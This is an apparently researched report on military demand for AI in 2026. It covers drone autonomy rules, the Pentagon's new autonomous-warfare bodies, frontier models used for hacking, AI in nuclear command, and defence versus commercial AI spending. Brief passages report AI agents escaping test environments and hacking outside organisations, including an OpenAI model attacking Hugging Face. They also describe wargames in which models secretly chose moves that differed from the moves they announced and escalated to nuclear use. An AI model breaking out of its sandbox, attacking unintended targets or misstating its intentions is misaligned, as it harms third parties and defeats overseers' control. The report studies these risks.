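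In the best-known estimate, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the middle of those ranges, an army needs nearly seven ordinary drones for each hit but only one or two guided ones. Even if guidance doubled the price of a drone, the cost of each hit would fall by 60%. Crews could also attack several times as many targets.

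These figures did not come from a controlled trial and may overstate how much the software helps. Crews probably save guided drones for targets they can see clearly, and camouflage or decoys could lower the success rate. But even half the reported gain would be large enough for an army to want guidance.

But guided drones were rare at first. Bondar reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million, or roughly one in 200. Supply has since grown. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million. There is no comparably good public count for Russia.

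Figures for drones of all kinds are much larger. CSIS reports that Ukraine fields around 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. In October 2025, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type long-range drones at Ukrainian cities, compared with 222 missiles. These totals are a poor measure of demand for AI, because a drone can fly to fixed coordinates or follow a pilot's commands without AI.

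### What the American rules require

The Pentagon's rules are in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive counts a weapon that picks its own targets as autonomous even if an operator can supervise it and call off the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

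Suppose a commander sends drones against a column of ten tanks that a scout has just found. The drones are semi-autonomous, even if their software decides which tank to hit first, because the column is a specific target group. If the commander instead tells them to destroy any enemy tank within a ten-kilometre square, they are autonomous, because a general class of targets is not a specific group under the directive. Just Security points out a gap between these two cases. If the column scatters before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may search for tanks that seem to have belonged to it.

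The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon must test weapons under realistic conditions, including ones in which an enemy tries to fool them. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions.

Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before units receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against incoming missiles and drones are also exempt, since such attacks can arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not cover mines, unarmed drones or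 cyberweapons.

The policy also does not ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for it, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) sets out to correct the misreading that the policy requires a person to approve each target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the "human judgment" it requires concerns decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander could satisfy the requirement by studying an area, concluding that only enemy vehicles are likely to be there, and releasing a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own.

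American officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, but they have said it may be compelled to do so if its competitors do. This is a security dilemma, and it makes the evidence about the V2U politically important. Even a doubtful report that Russia has developed such a weapon could persuade the United States to follow.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, and it is uncertain whether the Pentagon met it. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the order, warning that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also said an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into such an attack so that an ally would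 expel American forces from its bases.

Congress may put some of the requirements into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write the existing review process into statute, require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, and create a central register of failures and near misses. In the same draft, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

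### From Replicator to Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon launched Replicator in 2023 to field thousands of "attritable" drones, meaning ones cheap enough to lose, by August 2025, mainly for a possible war with China. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that the programme faced immense technological and personnel challenges. Press reports put the number delivered by the deadline in the hundreds.

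The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) in late 2025, and the group then absorbed Replicator. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, described DAWG as a "pathfinder" that tests companies' drones and control software and gives the companies immediate feedback (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*). The Pentagon has asked Congress to raise the group's funding from about $226 million to roughly $54 billion. In mid-2026 Hegseth put the group under a new manager for all unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

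On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star commander. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it would have "service-like authorities", which would give it some of the army's or navy's powers to buy equipment and develop its own specialists. US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, created a separate regional command with almost the same name in April.

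The new command does not exist yet. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead Project Agincourt, the team preparing it, set out a schedule in a memo dated 30 November. They plan to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new combatant command needs legislation, but West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass any, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon therefore seems prepared to build much of the organisation without it.

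The urgency has practical causes. The United States used 155 aircraft to rescue the two-person crew of an F-15E fighter it lost over Iran in April 2026. Benjamin Jensen, a CSIS expert on future war, told Task & Purpose that Iranian drones costing $100,000 had destroyed radars worth millions. The November memo gives the command the job of building cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange" by destroying targets that cost the enemy more than the weapons cost the United States.

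Money alone may not achieve this. CSIS argues that getting different manufacturers' drones to work together is harder than buying them. Ukraine does this with Delta, its shared battlefield software, which began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas region. Delta grew as units asked for more features, whereas American programmes usually start from a grand plan and take years to reach the user. Getting drones to work together depends on organisation and software standards, so a more capable AI model would not solve the problem.

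### Does a drone need a frontier model?

Most drones could not run a frontier model on board. Ukrainian military intelligence found that the V2U, perhaps the most autonomous drone in the war, carries a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor, a small module that draws a few tens of watts at most. A frontier model runs on groups of data-centre chips, each of which can draw 1,000 watts. The software on a drone is usually a specialised image-recognition model that recognises a limited set of objects and cannot write a paragraph or plan a campaign.

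The software that guides a drone also has to be fast. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres every second, so it has to correct its aim many times a second. A large model that took two seconds to process each image would be useless, however accurate it was.

The drone could send its pictures to a frontier model in a distant data centre, but it would need a radio link, which jamming can cut. Jamming creates much of the demand for on-board guidance, so armies have reason to use models small enough to run on the drone itself.

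Cost is another reason to use small models on drones. The Auterion contract works out at about $1,500 a kit, and an army that expects to lose thousands of drones a month has good reason to choose the cheapest computer that does the job. Spending on these kits may well speed up the development of small vision models and rugged electronics, but it gives OpenAI or Anthropic little reason to train a larger general-purpose model. Even a very large drone order would therefore be weak evidence that military demand is speeding up frontier AI development.

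The dangers differ as well. An autonomous drone can kill the wrong people, and a badly designed swarm could do so on a large scale. But a small attack drone has a short battery life and a narrow set of abilities, and it usually destroys itself when it attacks. It cannot copy itself or resist its makers' attempts to correct it.

Militaries are more likely to use frontier models in the software that directs many drones at once. This software runs in command posts, which have room for larger computers and often a connection to a data centre. The American company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for a future in which AI agents "plan, test, and execute" operations in several steps. As Just Security describes it, the agents would work alongside officers and propose courses of action to commanders. A general-purpose model might turn an order such as "keep this road closed until morning"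 into tasks for 200 drones, then revise the plan when half of them are lost.

It is still unclear how much this work needs a frontier model. Delta already keeps drones out of one another's way, and conventional software can match available drones to a list of targets. A language model would be most useful when orders are vague or the situation is unfamiliar, but its mistakes would also be hardest to predict then.

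In early 2026, the Pentagon took action against Anthropic after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. This is good evidence that the Pentagon wants permission to use the models in such weapons, but not that it has a weapon that depends on them.

CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover command software as well as the drones it directs. Under that definition, a frontier model that chose a drone swarm's targets without human approval would itself be an autonomous weapon, even if it ran hundreds of kilometres from the fighting.

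## How is AI used in cyber operations and around nuclear weapons?

Frontier models are far better suited to hacking than to flying drones. Hacking is mostly reading and writing code, the model can run in a distant data centre, and a delay of a few seconds seldom matters. Cyber operations are therefore the clearest case in which a more capable general-purpose model gives a military something it wants. The use for such models in nuclear forces is much less obvious, and governments have promised to keep people in charge of those forces, but an error there could do the most harm.

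### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider crash a program, steal its data or take over the computer. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability. An attacker needs both a vulnerability and a method of taking advantage of it, which is called an exploit.

A language model looks for vulnerabilities much as a human specialist does. It reads the code, identifies places where the program might mishandle input, tests each guess and tries again. Many copies can work at once, so they can check far more code than a human team could.

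Finding software flaws helps both defenders, who can repair them, and attackers, who can use them to break in. Even exploits help defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. But the defender then has to write a patch and get every user to install it, while the attacker needs only one unpatched machine. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in popular software has to choose between reporting it and keeping it for later use.

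### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. It instead gave access to large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

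Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, the ability was largely a by-product of skills that civilian customers pay for, and no military had to commission it.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in an impressive announcement, so outside tests matter. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. In three of ten attempts, it also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. But nobody was defending the network, and the test didn't penalize actions that would have set off alarms. The result shows that Mythos could take over a small, poorly defended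 network, but it doesn't establish that the model could break into a well-guarded military one.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending on finding them had also risen sharply. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The clearest advance was therefore in writing exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do.

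Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that people could no longer check and patch flaws as fast as AI found them. The company expected many others to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

That month the US government ordered Anthropic, on national-security grounds, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic cut off every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The cut-off was temporary, and by October Anthropic was offering a later Mythos model to vetted security professionals.

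Here, national-security concern held back a frontier model, at least for a while. But the order only restricted who could use the models, and did not stop the development of better ones. Evidence that a capability is dangerous can also increase demand for it, when people fear that a rival will get it too. Anthropic itself treated the danger as an argument for speed. It wrote in April that the new capabilities were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

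### What the American military does with AI hackers

US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's computer network operations, openly wants AI for attack as well as defence. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then its chief AI officer, told reporters in April that it would use the strongest models available, even Chinese ones, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). He said that existing military rules would protect civilians, and that if the command trained a model to "go hack an entire country", it would know about the hospitals and schools beforehand. He also ruled out releasing any tool without human oversight.

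*Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reported that Cyber Command's request for one programme, "AI for Cyber Operations", rose from $5 million for fiscal 2026 to $138 million for fiscal 2027. The new total is not much more than the value of the free use that Anthropic offered to defenders, though secret budgets could be far larger.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, has used Anthropic's Mythos model, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At the time of the report, the Pentagon was trying to exclude Anthropic from its contracts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarises a later Financial Times report that the NSA uses the model for offensive operations. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers work at the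 agency to adapt it, though it is unclear whether they take part in live operations. Maven could switch to other companies' models after the dispute, but the NSA used a blacklisted company's product, which suggests that it valued this particular model. This is better evidence of military demand for frontier capability than anything in targeting or drones.

By contrast, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of the army's own cyber command, said it had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of what they cost to run (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*). The command has built its own agents, and 17 teams of them search the Pentagon's networks every day. Eubank said in October that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months (Ceder 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI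 equilibrium*). He did not compare the quality of the work, but if he is even roughly right, some of the largest time savings do not require the best model.

Eubank added that people currently oversee all of the agents' work, and that a board is considering which tasks agents could do unsupervised. The command may want to go much further. For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) obtained documents that the command had circulated to possible contractors about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. They describe agents that would navigate networks on their own and be capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". The programme is at an early stage and has not yet produced a weapon. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, called such systems "incredibly dangerous" because AI has already attacked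 computers that were not its intended targets.

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. In one case, DefenseScoop reported, an OpenAI model attacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face. People are also using agents to carry out deliberate attacks. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the army's Cyber Institute, dates the first documented autonomous cyberattack to September 2025 and argues that the technology is outpacing the means of deploying it responsibly.

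These incidents are much closer to loss of control than a drone hitting the wrong truck is. A hacking agent learns to get past restrictions and operate on other people's machines, and an AI evading its makers would need the same skills. Civilian models acquired those skills without military help, but a military that trains agents to work unsupervised inside hostile networks would be rewarding behaviour that safety researchers are trying to prevent.

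### Four places for AI in nuclear command

The least risky uses of AI in nuclear forces are routine. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025) identifies possible benefits in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance. The worries are about using AI in early warning, decision support, communications and launch authority.

Early-warning satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and radars then track the missiles. AI might identify a real launch sooner, but nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train the system on tests and simulations. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more. He was relying on his understanding of American strategy, which was not in the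 satellite's data.

Decision-support software would combine reports about a crisis and set out a leader's options, much as Maven does for ordinary targets. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) repeats a warning by Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He fears that a picture AI assembles from many sources "may create false confidence" in the information behind nuclear decisions. Even a president who keeps full authority over the weapons could order a launch because of a mistake in that picture.

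Communications networks carry the leader's orders to submarines, bombers and missile crews. AI could help protect these networks, but Rendall and colleagues warn that an enemy's AI could threaten them. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. If its leaders suspected this, they might feel pressure to launch while they still could.

Few people want to give a machine launch authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons, although one state came close to doing so long before modern AI.

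### The dead hand

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, known in the West as the "dead hand", to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the country's leaders. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. It would then monitor sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and check whether the high command was still in contact. If it detected explosions and the high command had gone silent, a few duty officers in a deep bunker would receive the authority to launch. They could send up rockets carrying radio transmitters that would order the surviving missiles to fire.

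Rendall and colleagues call the dead hand a precedent for automating launch decisions. The precedent is imperfect, since by these accounts people still made the final choice, but the motive behind the system could easily return. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states losing ground, and War on the Rocks describes Russia as a possible candidate. Even an unfounded fear that AI could help a rival destroy its nuclear forces might make automation attractive to a state.

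A dead hand can let leaders wait when an alarm sounds. If they are sure of retaliation, they don't have to launch before the first warheads land. But a fully automatic version would remove the last person who could recognise a false alarm, and other states might not know it existed.

### What nuclear states have promised

At a meeting in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022 to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The Trump administration repeated most of the 2022 wording in May 2026.

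The word "informing" in the 2022 promise makes a large difference. Suppose an AI system reports 200 incoming missiles and recommends an immediate response, and the president agrees. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, because a human made the decision, but it might break the 2022 promise if nobody had checked the warning.

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* also records statements by Russia, India and Pakistan, but none by Israel or North Korea. Russia promises that human judgment will play a "decisive role" but opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the law does not define it. The major nuclear states have not agreed on definitions and are not holding talks on how to apply or enforce the principle of keeping a human in the loop. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at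 the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) points out that even their national positions are unclear. One government might mean that a person must approve any action before it happens, and another that a person can stop an automatic process. Outsiders would struggle to verify either arrangement because it depends on software and procedures that states keep secret.

These promises are weak evidence that fear of catastrophe can restrain military AI, because governments gave up little by making them. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the subject of the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit" and considers fully autonomous nuclear weapons unlikely anyway. Leaders rarely want to hand their most important decision to anyone else. A promise to keep AI out of early warning would be a better test, since some armed forces want to use it there.

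### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when playing national leaders. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

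*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed of these experiments, a set of 21 games played by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a fictional nuclear superpower against one of the others or a copy of itself. Every turn, it assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced a move and secretly chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at once, and their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

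Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited use in a theatre of war, were used in 20 of the 21 games (95%). At least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76% of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions. After a nuclear move, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

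GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time.

These percentages are a poor guide to what would happen in a real crisis. Every game had a winner, and some scenarios warned the models that an opportunity might not come again. A player who wants to win a game in which nobody really dies has little reason to avoid nuclear weapons. The accident rule also took effect in 86% of the games and could only push them towards war. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and the companies have since released newer models.

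The change in GPT-5.2 is more informative, although Payne cannot be certain that time pressure caused it, because the games with deadlines also had different storylines. In the games without deadlines, the model seemed cautious, perhaps too cautious. Real crises usually involve time pressure, so a military that tested an advisory model only in relaxed exercises could be badly wrong about the advice it would get in an emergency.

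The realistic concern is language models advising leaders on nuclear decisions, since, as Payne notes, no one proposes that the models should make them. His games had no human leader who could question or reject a model's recommendation, so they cannot show how often a president with a few minutes to decide would do so.

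## How much of AI's funding comes from defence?

Armed forces now mostly buy AI that companies developed for civilian customers. In the field's early decades, the American military paid for much of the research, and it twice withdrew a large part of the money. The effects of those cuts give some idea of how much AI depended on the military then. How much it depends on the military now can partly be calculated.

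### When the Pentagon was the main patron

In the late 1950s the US Office of Naval Research supported Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks. The largest funder of AI research in the 1960s was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA), which the Pentagon created in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The agency gave millions of dollars a year to laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and at first let researchers choose their own problems.

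Defence money probably made early AI advance faster, because hardly anyone else would have paid for the research. A computer could cost millions of dollars, and no company expected to make money from a program that proved theorems or stacked toy blocks.

The agencies funding AI research gradually became less patient. In 1966 a committee sponsored by the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Science Foundation concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and American support for it nearly ended. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research not directly related to a specific military function. DARPA then spent about $15 million over five years developing programs to understand speech. The best of them, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, recognised about 1,000 words, but it was slow and could handle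 only sentences with a rigid grammar. The programme ended in 1976 without a successor.

Researchers call these lean years the first "AI winter". Losing military money hurt the American laboratories, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the disappointing results that led to the cuts. In Britain, where the main funder was a civilian research council, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led to similar cuts in 1973.

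The military returned to AI in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost DARPA about $1 billion over ten years. It did so partly because American officials worried about losing their lead to Japan, which had announced a "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers. DARPA promised the armed forces a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the navy. The vehicle could eventually follow a road slowly, but it had trouble with shadows and changes in the light. The Japanese project also fell well short of its goals.

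Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, cut AI funding sharply in 1987. He thought that expert systems, programs built from rules supplied by specialists, were little more than clever programming. The initiative put more of its money into fast parallel computers until it wound down in 1993. The commercial market for specialised AI computers also collapsed in 1987, so companies could not replace the lost funding, and the field entered its second AI winter.

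The most useful military product of the period, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), arrived after enthusiasm had faded. It helped planners schedule the movement of people and supplies. Its developers built a prototype in eight weeks, and in 1991 the military used it to plan the transport of equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia for the Gulf War. By a widely repeated estimate, within four years DART had saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI in the previous three decades. If that is even roughly right, the research was a good investment for the Pentagon. But it did not lead to another boom, and DART, which solved one kind of scheduling problem well, was a long way from general-purpose AI.

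### What happened when the money stopped

AI research slowed but did not stop. Many researchers moved to narrower problems or described their work as machine learning or pattern recognition. Companies took up some of the work. Bell Labs used neural networks to read handwritten cheques, and IBM developed statistical methods for recognising speech. DARPA never left the field completely, so nobody can say how AI would have done without military support.

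The Pentagon contributed little directly to the breakthrough that led to today's systems. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main advocates of neural networks, left the United States for Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked the military funding of AI. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a large margin with a neural network trained on two graphics chips made for video games. Google bought their company the next year and the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Commercial funding soon far exceeded anything DARPA had offered.

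But the Pentagon had paid for some of the groundwork. The Office of Naval Research had supported an influential 1986 paper by Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams on training neural networks. DARPA had helped fund Ian Buck's work at Stanford on using graphics chips for general-purpose computing, which led to CUDA, the Nvidia software that the 2012 team relied on.

Military funding seems to have mattered most when AI research had few other large funders, as in the 1970s and late 1980s, when its withdrawal slowed research. By the mid-2010s, withdrawing it would have had much less effect because technology companies were competing for the same researchers.

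### The $102.5 billion request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for far more money for AI than it had ever spent on it. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $102.5 billion under the heading "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", divided as follows.

| Item | Request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Drones, defences against drones, and the bases, staff and software to operate them |
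| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Data centres and other computing for military AI |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Secret |
| AI Pace Setting Projects | $0.5 billion | Projects in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance |

Much of the drone money has little to do with AI. It includes $14.4 billion for defending more than 250 sites against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics, such as leased sites and container platforms. Only $4.5 billion is for the software and testing that would let drones from different makers work together. The $53.6 billion is part of a larger drone request, which Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts at $75 billion across the budget.

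The $46 billion for computing is much more relevant to frontier models, which need large data centres to train and run. The Pentagon complains that its units buy AI chips in small, disconnected groups. It wants larger systems owned by the government, and some owned and run by contractors. The plan mentions a "strategic training core", so the Pentagon may intend to train or adapt large models itself. It also includes regional computing centres near combatant commands and small computing systems in shipping containers that troops could take with them. The regional centres and containers would mainly run models that someone else had already trained.

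The sum of $46 billion is large compared with the cost of a single data-centre project. Meta's vast Hyperion site in Louisiana, for example, is a $27 billion project (Goldman, 2026, *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year*). If the Pentagon spent all $46 billion on computing in one place, it could probably train a frontier model. The money would do much less to advance frontier AI if it were spread across regional centres, containers and supporting equipment.

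When AI chips are scarce, military orders might slow AI companies down a little, because a company can't buy a chip that has gone to a military data centre. These orders would speed up AI development overall only if they led manufacturers to produce more chips, or if the military used its chips to make advances that companies would not have made.

### What Congress did

The $102.5 billion was only a request, and its approval was less certain than usual. Congress normally funds the Pentagon through annual appropriations, but this money was part of a separate, one-time $350 billion package of mandatory spending. Republicans hoped to pass the package through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve a budget bill by simple majority.

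The plan was in trouble within weeks. In June Senator Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said that another reconciliation bill was "really not an option". In July House Republicans proposed a framework with $60 billion for defence, about a sixth of the $350 billion requested, and the House adopted it by two votes. Mesa (2026) reports in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* that the Senate did not vote on a framework before the November midterm elections. Trump then demanded that senators pass the full amount before Democrats took control of both chambers in January. At least two Republican senators opposed the bill, and the party could lose only three votes and still pass it.

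Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee tried to save part of the package by moving it into the regular budget. Their draft bill, covered in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 19 November 2026), moves nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion. The committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion for long-term missile contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile-defence system and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters. Those three items appear to take up about $56 billion of the $69 billion. That would leave at most $13 billion for everything else, so the draft can't have moved anything close to the full $46 billion for AI computing. Drones and counter-drone systems receive $6.2 billion, compared with the $53.6 billion requested.

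The committee objected more to the method than to the aims. It wanted annual funding, arguing that military progress depends on steady increases rather than "one-time infusions of cash alone". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* adds that the Pentagon had committed only half the money from the previous reconciliation package almost a year after it passed. Even if Congress had approved the $46 billion at once, much of it might have remained unspent well into 2027 or 2028.

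The House defence spending bill requires scrutiny of data centres proposed for military bases, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026).

By early December Congress had not agreed on a full-year defence budget, and a temporary funding measure was due to expire on 11 December. Budget analyst Todd Harrison saw "zero" chance of Congress approving even the $1.15 trillion regular request (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). On 8 December the House and Senate released versions of the annual defence policy bill with a $1.141 trillion top line, which suggests more support for a large budget than Harrison expected (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*). But the policy bill only authorises spending, and the Pentagon can't spend the money until Congress appropriates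 it.

This fits poorly with the idea that military demand overrides everything else. Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, the country had been at war with Iran that year, and the defence secretary was calling AI a race. Congress still put missiles and aircraft ahead of AI computing, for ordinary budgetary reasons. Fear of losing control of AI played no visible part in the dispute.

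### What the technology companies spend

Commercial spending has grown much faster. Goldman reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent just over $200 billion on buildings, chips and other capital goods in 2024 and about $410 billion in 2025. In January 2026 they planned to spend around $640 billion that year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a tally of the companies' announcements, reports that by late October the planned total was $720–740 billion and they had already spent more than $515 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the 2026 total at as much as $828 billion with SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI. That is close to the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on its entire military.

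The Pentagon's AI items, excluding drones, come to $48.9 billion. This is about 7% of the $700 billion that the four companies' plans had reached by spring, 6.7% of the October midpoint of $730 billion, and about 6% of the total that includes SpaceX. Counting all the drone money as AI would raise the share to 14% of the October midpoint, but most of the drone money would buy aircraft, air defences and logistics.

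These percentages are rough. The Pentagon's request is for the year from October 2026 to September 2027, while the companies' plans cover calendar 2026 and are mostly complete. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend about $1 trillion in 2027, which would lower the Pentagon's percentage to 5%. The spending also covers different things. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and only about $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter went to its cloud business. But the four companies' capital spending leaves out researchers' salaries, electricity and everything that smaller or Chinese companies spend.

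The military total is incomplete too, because it omits secret programmes and any AI money in the Pentagon's regular budget. Some money could also appear in both totals, since a contractor that builds a data centre for the military may count the cost as its own capital spending.

If the true military figure were twice as high and only two-thirds of the four companies' spending were for AI, the ratio would be about 20%. That would be large enough to matter, but it assumes that Congress funds the request in full and that the hidden spending is as large as the visible request.

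The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) counts at least $75 billion in Pentagon spending on AI-driven programmes since 2016, including up to $9 billion for data centres and computing. The count leaves out secret programmes and those whose use of AI is unclear. The total averages about $7.5 billion a year, or roughly 1% of what the four companies are spending in 2026.

American defence money has therefore probably equalled at most a few per cent of the big companies' spending in recent years, and it would reach about 7% if Congress funded the Pentagon's whole request. This only weakly supports the claim that defence money is the reason frontier AI is advancing so fast. The companies doubled their capital spending between 2024 and 2025, before the Pentagon made its request.

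### What AI companies earn from governments

Capital spending is only one way to measure dependence. A company could build its data centres with private money and still rely on the military as a customer.

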